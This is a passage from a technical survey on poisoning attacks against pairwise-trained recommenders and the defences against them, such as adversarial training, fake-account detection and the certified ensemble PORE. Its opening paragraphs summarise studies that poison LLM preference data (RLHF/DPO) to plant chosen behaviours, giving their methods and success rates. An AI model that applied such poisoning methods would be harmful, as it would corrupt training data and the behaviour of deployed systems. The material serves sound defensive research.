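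Honest data also counteracts poisoning less in preference training than in BPR. In BPR training, every genuine interaction can produce a triple with the target as the negative, whereas an honest comparison counteracts poisoned preference data only if the losing response happens to show the promoted attribute. However, each poisoned comparison is a single training example, while one fake account gives BPR many possible triples.

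The closest parallel to item promotion is *Best-of-Venom* (2024), in which an attacker tries to make a language model mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light. The attacker creates the poisoned comparisons by having another language model write a reply similar to the one the labeller preferred, but with the entity mentioned in the desired tone. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests related attacks, poisoning 3% of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, to insert content and 5% of another dataset to make responses worse. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how many comparisons an attacker needs to enforce a chosen behaviour under RLHF and under DPO.

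An attacker who can alter existing labels can also swap the winner and the loser. *RLHFPoison* (2023) uses such swaps to make a model's responses longer. Its method looks for pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one and discards those whose swap would greatly change a clean reward model's loss. That change equals the absolute gap between the two rewards, so the method keeps pairs on which the clean model has only a weak preference. After the swap, these pairs have a gradient weight of about 0.5, whereas the discarded pairs would have weights closer to 1. The attacker therefore gives up some influence per example to preserve the model's general quality. An attacker promoting an obscure item doesn't make this trade-off, because the triples that most contradict the model's preferences move the item furthest.

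*SAFER* (2025) flipped 0.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the preference labels and tested the resulting reward models on safety and general chat. When reward scores guided the choice of labels to flip, performance on both tests fell as the share grew. Between the lowest and highest shares, one model's score dropped from about 90 to 78 on safety and from about 89 to 58 on general chat. This resembles an untargeted attack on a recommender more than an attempt to promote an item.

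*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a targeted attack on DPO. Models already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF were trained for one pass through preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI and the rejected one conveyed similar information without it. The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on Pythia and 7% on Qwen, two open language models.

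Both models nevertheless learned the poisoned preference, since they gave the attacker's response the higher probability in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. A pairwise loss only trains a model to make one response more probable than another, and both can remain far less probable than what the model usually writes. Similarly, a target item in a recommender can overtake thousands of other items without entering anyone's top ten.

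## Defences for pairwise-trained recommenders

A fake account's interactions enter the log, the sampler turns them into triples, the loss weights each triple, and the updates move the embeddings, which changes the recommendations. A platform can intervene at each of these stages. In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide defences into those that filter out poisoned data before training and those that make training itself more robust. A platform can also train many models on small samples of users and combine their outputs by voting. This makes mathematical guarantees possible, but so far none covers attacks that promote items.

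### Discounting triples that the model fits badly

BPR gives a triple with score gap $x$ the weight $1-\sigma(x)$, so a fake triple that contradicts the model gets almost full weight. The most direct remedy is to change the loss. A truncated loss ignores every triple whose loss exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A re-weighted loss multiplies each triple's loss by a power of the probability that the model gives to the recorded order:

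$$\ell_{trunc}(x) = \begin{cases} -\ln\sigma(x), & -\ln\sigma(x) \le \tau \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \ell_{rew}(x) = -\,\sigma(x)^{\beta}\,\ln\sigma(x)$$

If training treats the multiplier $\sigma(x)^\beta$ as a constant during each update, the re-weighted triple has weight $\sigma(x)^\beta\,(1-\sigma(x))$. With $\beta = 1$, a fake triple at a gap of −4 has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.98. A genuine triple at a gap of 4 has the same weight, whereas without re-weighting the fake triple would move its item 55 times as far as the genuine one. Truncation at $\tau = 2$ drops every triple with a gap below −1.85.

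Both rules also suppress genuine purchases that the model did not predict, such as a camping customer's first novel. If the model scores the novel 4 points below a popular tent, re-weighting reduces that purchase's influence by a factor of about 55, and truncation removes it. This harms obscure items most, because their few genuine buyers are often people for whom the model predicted something else, and truncation may discard the triples these items need.

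Re-weighting also weakens the genuine users' resistance to a rising target. In the earlier pull-and-push example, plain BPR needs 1.86 fake pulls for every genuine push to bring the target level with a strong competitor. With the re-weighted loss at $\beta = 1$, the ratio is

$$a = \frac{\sigma(1-s)\,\sigma(s-1)}{\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)}$$

which is 1.27 at $s = 1$. The target therefore needs about a third fewer fake accounts to draw level. The ratio never falls below 0.37, however low the target's score, so a weaker attack cannot hold the target anywhere and it sinks. On MovieLens-1M, where 1% fake users supply 0.22 pulls per push, re-weighting would defeat an attack that was already failing. On Steam, where they supply 1.70, the target would settle at 1.70 instead of 0.93 and overtake the competitor. The climb would be slow, since a target that starts 4 points behind gets only a fiftieth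 of the usual pull, and training might end first.

Both rules also fail to distinguish fake triples from genuine ones at the start of training, when all gaps are near zero. As training continues, the fake account's embedding turns towards the target, so its triples become well fitted and pass the filter. These conclusions follow from the formulas and a one-dimensional example, not from experiments with fake users.

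Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, tested a related defence, StDenoise, which uses the similarity between a user's embedding and an item's embedding to remove interactions that look like noise. They promoted five obscure items with 1% fake users on three datasets: Gowalla (29,858 users and 40,981 items), Yelp2018 (31,668 users and 38,048 items) and MIND, a news dataset (141,920 users and 36,214 items). The attackers did not know the victim model and used random fillers, the bandwagon attack, Tang and colleagues' optimised attack, and DP Attack, designed for deep-learning recommenders. Without an attack, no user had any of the targets in their top 50.

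StDenoise worked best against random fillers. With LightGCN on Yelp2018, it cut the target hit ratio at 50 from 0.381% to 0.058%. But under Tang's attack on the same model and data, the ratio rose from 1.761% to 5.965%, or from about 560 users per target to about 1,890. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, StDenoise raised the targets' exposure under all four attacks. A likely reason is that optimised fake histories resemble those of genuine users, so the filter keeps them and removes real interactions that would have pushed the target down. StDenoise also reduced the share of held-out items in users' top 20 by between 6% and 9% for matrix factorisation on the three datasets, even without an attack.

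### Adversarial personalised ranking

A different approach keeps every triple and trains embeddings that still rank items well after a small shift. He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, first measured how fragile BPR's embeddings are. On Gowalla, shifting every embedding by a length of 0.4 in a random direction reduced NDCG at 100 by 1.6%, while shifting them by the same length in the directions that most increased the BPR loss reduced it by 21.2%.

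Their remedy, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), adds the loss at the worst nearby point to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{APR}(\Theta) = \mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta) + \lambda_{adv}\,\mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta+\Delta_{adv}), \qquad \Delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\hat\Theta+\Delta)$$

Here $\hat\Theta$ denotes the fixed current parameters, $\epsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation to each embedding, and $\lambda_{adv}$ weights the second term. Training alternates between finding the perturbation (the inner step) and updating the model (the outer step).

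The exact inner maximum is out of reach, so He and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line around the current point and move a distance $\epsilon$ along its gradient. For one triple under matrix factorisation this gives

$$\Delta_u = -\epsilon\,\frac{q_i-q_j}{\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert}, \qquad \Delta_i = -\epsilon\,\frac{p_u}{\lVert p_u\rVert}, \qquad \Delta_j = \epsilon\,\frac{p_u}{\lVert p_u\rVert}$$

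The positive item moves away from the user, the negative item moves closer, and the user moves against the difference between the two items. Multiplying out the disturbed embeddings gives the disturbed gap:

$$\tilde x = x - \epsilon\,\big(2\lVert p_u\rVert + \lVert q_i-q_j\rVert\big) + 2\epsilon^2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $p_u$ and $q_i - q_j$. For the triple (Ana, tent, boots) in the imaginary shop, the gap is 0.10. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it becomes −0.09, so a tiny shift reverses the order of the two items.

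The outer step then keeps the disturbance fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on both terms:

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma(x))\frac{\partial x}{\partial\Theta} + \lambda_{adv}\,(1-\sigma(\tilde x))\frac{\partial\tilde x}{\partial\Theta} - 2\lambda\Theta\right]$$

*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) describes how APR holds the disturbance fixed and minimises the BPR loss both with and without it. When $\lambda_{adv} = 1$, the ordinary term for Ana's triple has a weight of 0.475 and the adversarial term adds 0.524. The model keeps learning from a narrow lead until it is wide enough to survive the disturbance.

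Xiangnan He and colleagues trained matrix factorisation with BPR for 1,000 passes through the data, until it had mostly converged, and then switched to APR. They reasoned that the disturbance is useful only once the model starts to overfit. On Yelp, the share of users whose held-out item appeared in the top 100 rose from 0.1721 to 0.1881. Across three datasets, APR improved on BPR by an average of 11.2%. Accuracy fell sharply once $\epsilon$, which sets the size of the disturbance, exceeded 1.

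The trained models also tolerated disturbance much better. The table shows the fall in NDCG after the worst-case shift, for shifts of two sizes.

| Dataset | BPR, shift of 0.5 | APR, shift of 0.5 | BPR, shift of 2 | APR, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 22.1% | 4.7% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | 9.5% | 2.6% | 55.7% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | 26.3% | 2.9% | 78.0% | 29.2% |

This experiment injected no fake users. It disturbed the finished model directly, in directions chosen to damage the ranking as a whole.

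### Small shifts and fake users

Tolerance of small shifts may not protect against promotion, partly because promotion can require a much larger shift. To raise the target's score by 4 points for a user whose embedding has length 1, an attacker must move the target's embedding by at least 4, eight times the $\epsilon$ of 0.5 that He and colleagues used. Fake users produce such a shift through thousands of updates, which training applies as if they were legitimate.

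APR also applies its extra term to fake triples, so the outer step trains the model to keep their false preferences under perturbation, as it does with real ones. If the platform follows the original schedule, the model has already fitted the fake accounts before APR begins.

The adversarial term changes the balance between pulls and pushes. Suppose the disturbance takes 2 points off every gap and $\lambda_{adv} = 1$. In the pull-and-push example, a target with a score of −2 needs 0.17 pulls per push to hold its position, compared with 0.05 under plain BPR, because genuine triples with wide gaps regain some weight. Drawing level with the competitor takes 1.38 pulls per push instead of 1.86. So a weak attack leaves the target lower than it would under plain BPR, while a strong one needs about a quarter fewer accounts to reach the top. The example fixes everything except the target's score,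 so it suggests what to look for in experiments but does not predict their results.

Later work tried to speed up APR and explain why it helps. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* connects APR to sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for training models towards parameters surrounded by a wide region of low loss. It argues that APR improves accuracy because models in these flat regions generalise better to new data. The paper proposes SharpCF, which replaces APR's inner step with a "trajectory loss" that measures how closely the current model matches its past states. It reports average accuracy gains of 18.1% over BPR and 6.82% over APR. SharpCF trains about as fast as BPR and twice as fast as APR, which needs an extra gradient computation at every update.

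The NeurIPS 2024 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which uses the single-item model described earlier, aims to prove that adversarial training reduces errors on both clean and poisoned data. Its theorems compare the two kinds of training after the same number of epochs. In that model, one adversarial update of a user's embedding $u$ with rating $r$ works out as

$$u \leftarrow \left(1-\frac{\alpha\lambda_{adv}\,\epsilon}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)u + \alpha\,(1+\lambda_{adv})\,r\,v$$

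where $v$ is the item's embedding. The first factor shrinks what the user's embedding has already learned, and the second makes the new step $1+\lambda_{adv}$ times as long as usual. The longer step remains even when $\epsilon$ is close to zero, because the adversarial loss is then just a second helping of the ordinary loss. Part of the proven advantage is therefore extra training in the same number of epochs. The model has only one item, so it cannot represent a target overtaking its competitors, and a fake user's effect on "recommendation error" is not the same as a promoted item's exposure.

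The analysis does suggest a practical change. The shrinking factor has to stay positive, so the largest safe disturbance grows with the length of the user's embedding. Zhang and colleagues' method, PamaCF, therefore sets each user's limit to

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert p_u\rVert-\overline{\lVert p\rVert}}{\overline{\lVert p\rVert}}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is a common scale and the bar marks the average over users. Someone with an embedding of average length gets $0.5\rho$, and someone with twice the average gets $0.73\rho$.

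*Improving the Shortest Plank*, largely by the same group, chooses the limits from observed attacks. Its experiments checked every 30 epochs which Gowalla users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never did, almost none did at every check, and many did at some checks but not others. Users with a low training loss were affected more often. The proposed explanation is that a model that fits a user closely also learns the false links between that user's history and the target. This also counts against truncation, which keeps the triples that the model fits well and drops the others.

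The resulting method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is meant to give those well-fitted users larger disturbances. If $\mathcal{L}_u$ is a user's loss, the printed limit is

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\;\sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_u-\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

This formula does the opposite of what the text describes. A user with half the average loss gets $0.12\rho$, and one with 1.5 times the average gets $0.88\rho$. The value also jumps from almost zero to almost $\rho$ as the loss passes the average. The experiments may have used a different formula, and the public code should show which one they used.

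### Target hit ratios with and without adversarial training

The VAT and PamaCF papers give the same figures for the undefended model, APR and SharpCF, so the two defences can be compared directly, but the papers are not independent tests of APR. The table shows target hit ratios at 50, in percent, for matrix factorisation with 1% fake users.

| Defence | Gowalla, random | Gowalla, bandwagon | Gowalla, DP Attack | Gowalla, Tang's attack | Yelp2018, random | Yelp2018, bandwagon | Yelp2018, DP Attack | Yelp2018, Tang's attack |
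|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
| APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
| SharpCF | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.303 | 0.350 | 0.034 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.152 |
| VAT | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.142 | 0.090 |
| PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

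APR reduced exposure under all four attacks on Yelp2018 but under only one on Gowalla, where it cut DP Attack's result by more than 80%. Exposure rose under the other three attacks on Gowalla, but this may be noise, since the random-filler figure of 0.201 has an error of 0.091. SharpCF made the model more accurate than BPR did but gave no protection. It raised exposure in every column on Gowalla and changed almost nothing on Yelp2018. So a flat region of low loss does not guarantee resistance to promotion. Contrastive training also improves accuracy but often increases a target's exposure.

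VAT and PamaCF did better than the undefended model in all eight columns, and PamaCF did at least as well as VAT in each. But the attacks had little success even against the undefended model. An item ranked at random among Gowalla's 40,981 would appear in the top 50 of 0.12% of users, or about 36 people, while Tang's attack on the undefended model reached 0.246%, or about 73. The relative improvements sound larger. Zhang and colleagues report that PamaCF cut attack success by an average of 44.92% compared with the best other defence (the results section says 49.92%), but that average includes a 95% reduction on MIND from about 11 users.

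LightGCN is a stronger test of the defences because the attacks worked better on it. APR and VAT both lowered the targets' exposure under all four attacks on both datasets. Under Tang's attack on Yelp2018, the hit ratio fell from 1.761% (about 560 users per target) to 1.139% with APR (about 360) and 0.927% with VAT (about 290). VAT removed nearly half of the exposure, but the target was still seven times as visible as an item ranked at random.

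Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy, which is its main advantage over the other defences. For matrix factorisation on clean Gowalla data, the share of held-out items in the top 20 rose from 11.35% to 13.06% with APR, 13.42% with VAT and 13.48% with PamaCF. On Yelp2018 it rose from 3.76% to 4.09%, 4.11% and 4.18% respectively. Part of the gain on Gowalla may come from a poorly tuned baseline. The undefended model's NDCG was 7.16% on clean data and 8.17% under DP Attack, and fake users are unlikely to have improved the ranking by 14%. Milogradskii and colleagues found that some BPR implementations perform up to 50% worse than the original, which is another reason for caution.

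Zhang and colleagues also tested VAT against a version of DP Attack that adapts to the defence, and report that VAT did better against it than against the ordinary version. An attacker who knows the defence can still run the ordinary attack, so a well-optimised informed attack should do at least as well. The result therefore suggests that the adaptive version was not the strongest available, which makes it weaker evidence for VAT than it seems. Zhang and colleagues did not adapt Tang's attack, the most effective of the four against LightGCN, because it depends closely on the form of the loss.

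### Detecting and removing fake accounts

Filtering out fake accounts before training keeps their triples out of the loss. Wang and colleagues divide the filters into three kinds. Supervised filters learn from labelled examples of fake accounts, unsupervised filters look for suspicious clusters, and the third kind assigns each account or interaction a degree of confidence. In federated systems the server cannot inspect users' histories, so robust averaging of their uploads plays a similar role.

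The usual error rates can mislead because fake accounts are rare. On a platform with 50 million genuine users and 25,000 fake accounts, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine users would flag 23,750 fakes and 500,000 genuine users. More than 95% of the flagged accounts would be genuine. If the platform deleted their histories, it would lose data from people whose behaviour is unusual, just as truncation loses data about rare tastes.

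The share of fake users that a detector has to catch depends on how sparse the data are. By the pull-and-push estimate, an attacker who adds 1% fake users to the Amazon phone data has 132 accounts and needs about 33 to match a strong competitor, so a filter would have to remove about three quarters of them. On Amazon-Book, the attacker has 1,391 accounts and needs 55, so the filter would have to remove 96%. On MovieLens-1M, the attacker has 60 accounts, which is far too few even without a filter. Fang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their filter removed most of the effect of a 0.5% attack on Yelp but only about a quarter of the effect of a 3% attack.

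*Improving the Shortest Plank* also tested GraphRfi, a detector that combines a graph neural network with a neural version of a random forest. It learned from examples of the random attack, so the random-filler columns below show its performance on the kind of attack used in training. The figures are target hit ratios at 50, in percent.

| Dataset and model | Random, no defence | Random, GraphRfi | Bandwagon, no defence | Bandwagon, GraphRfi |
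|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.154 |
| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.234 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.710 |
| Yelp2018, matrix factorisation | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.058 |
| Yelp2018, LightGCN | 0.381 | 0.434 | 1.286 | 0.958 |
| MIND, matrix factorisation | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| MIND, LightGCN | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.093 |

The paper describes GraphRfi as robust against attacks like those in its training data, but exposure fell substantially in only one of the six random-filler tests. Against the bandwagon attack, exposure fell in three tests and rose in three. Accuracy for matrix factorisation fell by 8% on Gowalla and by 1% or less on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute these losses to misclassified users, but they do not report how often fake users were missed or real customers wrongly flagged.

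LLM4Dec, a detector that gives a large language model information about the items, did better on MIND, the only dataset in the study with the text it needs. It cut the bandwagon attack's hit ratio from 0.169% to 0.083% for matrix factorisation and from 0.149% to 0.104% for LightGCN. Accuracy for matrix factorisation barely changed (1.200% compared with 1.204%). VAT left lower hit ratios for both models, at 0.032% and 0.065%.

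An attacker who knows how a detector works can design accounts that avoid the patterns it looks for. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, in which each new defence stops existing attacks until someone designs an attack for that defence. Its method is meant to end this cycle with a guarantee that holds for any fake history.

### What PORE certifies

PORE relies on the fact that a small random sample of users probably contains no fakes. It draws many samples of $s$ users each and trains a separate recommender on each sample. Each recommender votes for $N'$ items for every user in its sample, and a user's final list is the $N$ items with the most votes. The individual recommenders can use any algorithm, and Jia and colleagues tried BPR and a nearest-neighbour method.

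The guarantee concerns a chosen set of items for each user, such as the items in the user's held-out test data. Let $I_u$ be that set, $M'$ any version of the data with at most $e$ added fake users, and $\mathcal{T}(M',u)$ the final list. PORE certifies a number $r$ such that

$$\min_{M'}\ |I_u\cap\mathcal{T}(M',u)| \ \ge\ r$$

So at least $r$ of the chosen items stay in the list whatever the fake accounts contain, even if each one interacts with the whole catalogue and the attacker knows everything about the system. The proof treats every recommender whose sample includes a fake user as if the attacker controlled its votes. An item is guaranteed to stay in the list if its lead in the vote is too large for those recommenders to overturn.

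Training a recommender on every possible sample is impossible, so Jia and colleagues train 100,000 of them, each on 200 of the 943 users in MovieLens-100K or 500 of the 6,040 in MovieLens-1M. Each recommender votes for one item per user, and the researchers calculate statistical bounds on the vote shares. With the default settings, the chance that the certified number is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%.

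Jia and colleagues report the certified accuracies in charts, but their theorem sets a simple ceiling on them. Let $c_e$ be the chance that a sample containing a given user includes none of the $e$ fakes:

$$c_e = \binom{n-1}{s-1}\bigg/\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of genuine users. When every recommender votes for one item, the $r$ safe items share the user's votes, so the weakest of them has at most $1/r$ of the total. Putting this into the theorem's condition gives $r < (N+1)\,c_e$. For lists of ten, the default settings allow at most the following.

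| Fake users | MovieLens-100K, clean samples | MovieLens-100K, items certified at best | MovieLens-1M, clean samples | MovieLens-1M, items certified at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 | 92% | 10 |
| 5 | 31% | 3 | 65% | 7 |
| 10 | 9% | 1 | 42% | 4 |
| 20 | 1% | 0 | 18% | 1 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0 | 8% | 0 |

Actual certified numbers are lower, because reaching the ceiling requires every recommender to spread its votes evenly over the safe items and give none to other items. Certified precision also cannot exceed the recommender's ordinary precision, which is about 0.35 on MovieLens-100K. A 1% attack means 9 fake users on MovieLens-100K and 60 on MovieLens-1M. Even in the ideal case, these settings certify one item per user on MovieLens-100K and none on MovieLens-1M.

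Smaller samples extend the guarantee because fewer of them contain fake users. With 50 users per sample on MovieLens-100K, about 62% of the samples would contain none of nine fake users. But each recommender would learn from less data, and Jia and colleagues describe sample size as a trade-off between accuracy without an attack and robustness under one. Their guarantee is still much better than that of an earlier certified defence for classifiers, which they extended to recommenders for comparison. On MovieLens-10M, the extended defence's certified accuracy fell to zero with a single fake user.

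Without an attack, voting reduces accuracy little, if at all. On MovieLens-100K, precision at 10 was 0.350 for plain BPR and 0.352 for the ensemble of BPR models, while recall fell from 0.182 to 0.173. On MovieLens-1M, precision rose from 0.324 to 0.363 and recall hardly changed. Training the ensemble takes much more computation. One hundred thousand models with 200 users each process about 21,000 times as many user histories as a single model trained on all of MovieLens-100K. The models can train in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but a small ensemble gives looser bounds and a smaller guarantee.

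PORE's guarantee covers attacks that degrade recommendations in general, not attacks that promote a particular item. If it protects nine of a user's ten recommendations, an attacker could still put the target item in the tenth place. The guarantee would rule this out only if $r = 10$ and $I_u$ is the user's original list. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against promotion to future work. Such a guarantee would limit how many genuine users could be shown the target.

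The same worst-case reasoning would prove little with the default settings. On MovieLens-100K, a single fake user appears in 21% of the recommenders that vote for a given genuine user. If all of those voted for the target, it would have 21% of the votes and reach the top ten, since ten other items cannot all have more than that. This assumption is very pessimistic because one account among 200 would rarely control a model's top recommendation for everyone in the sample. PORE has to make it because the proof uses nothing about how the individual recommenders learn. Jia and colleagues suggest tightening the bound by limiting how many items a fake user can interact with and by using knowledge of the underlying algorithm. For BPR, a natural starting point is the limit on how far one triple can move the target's embedding.
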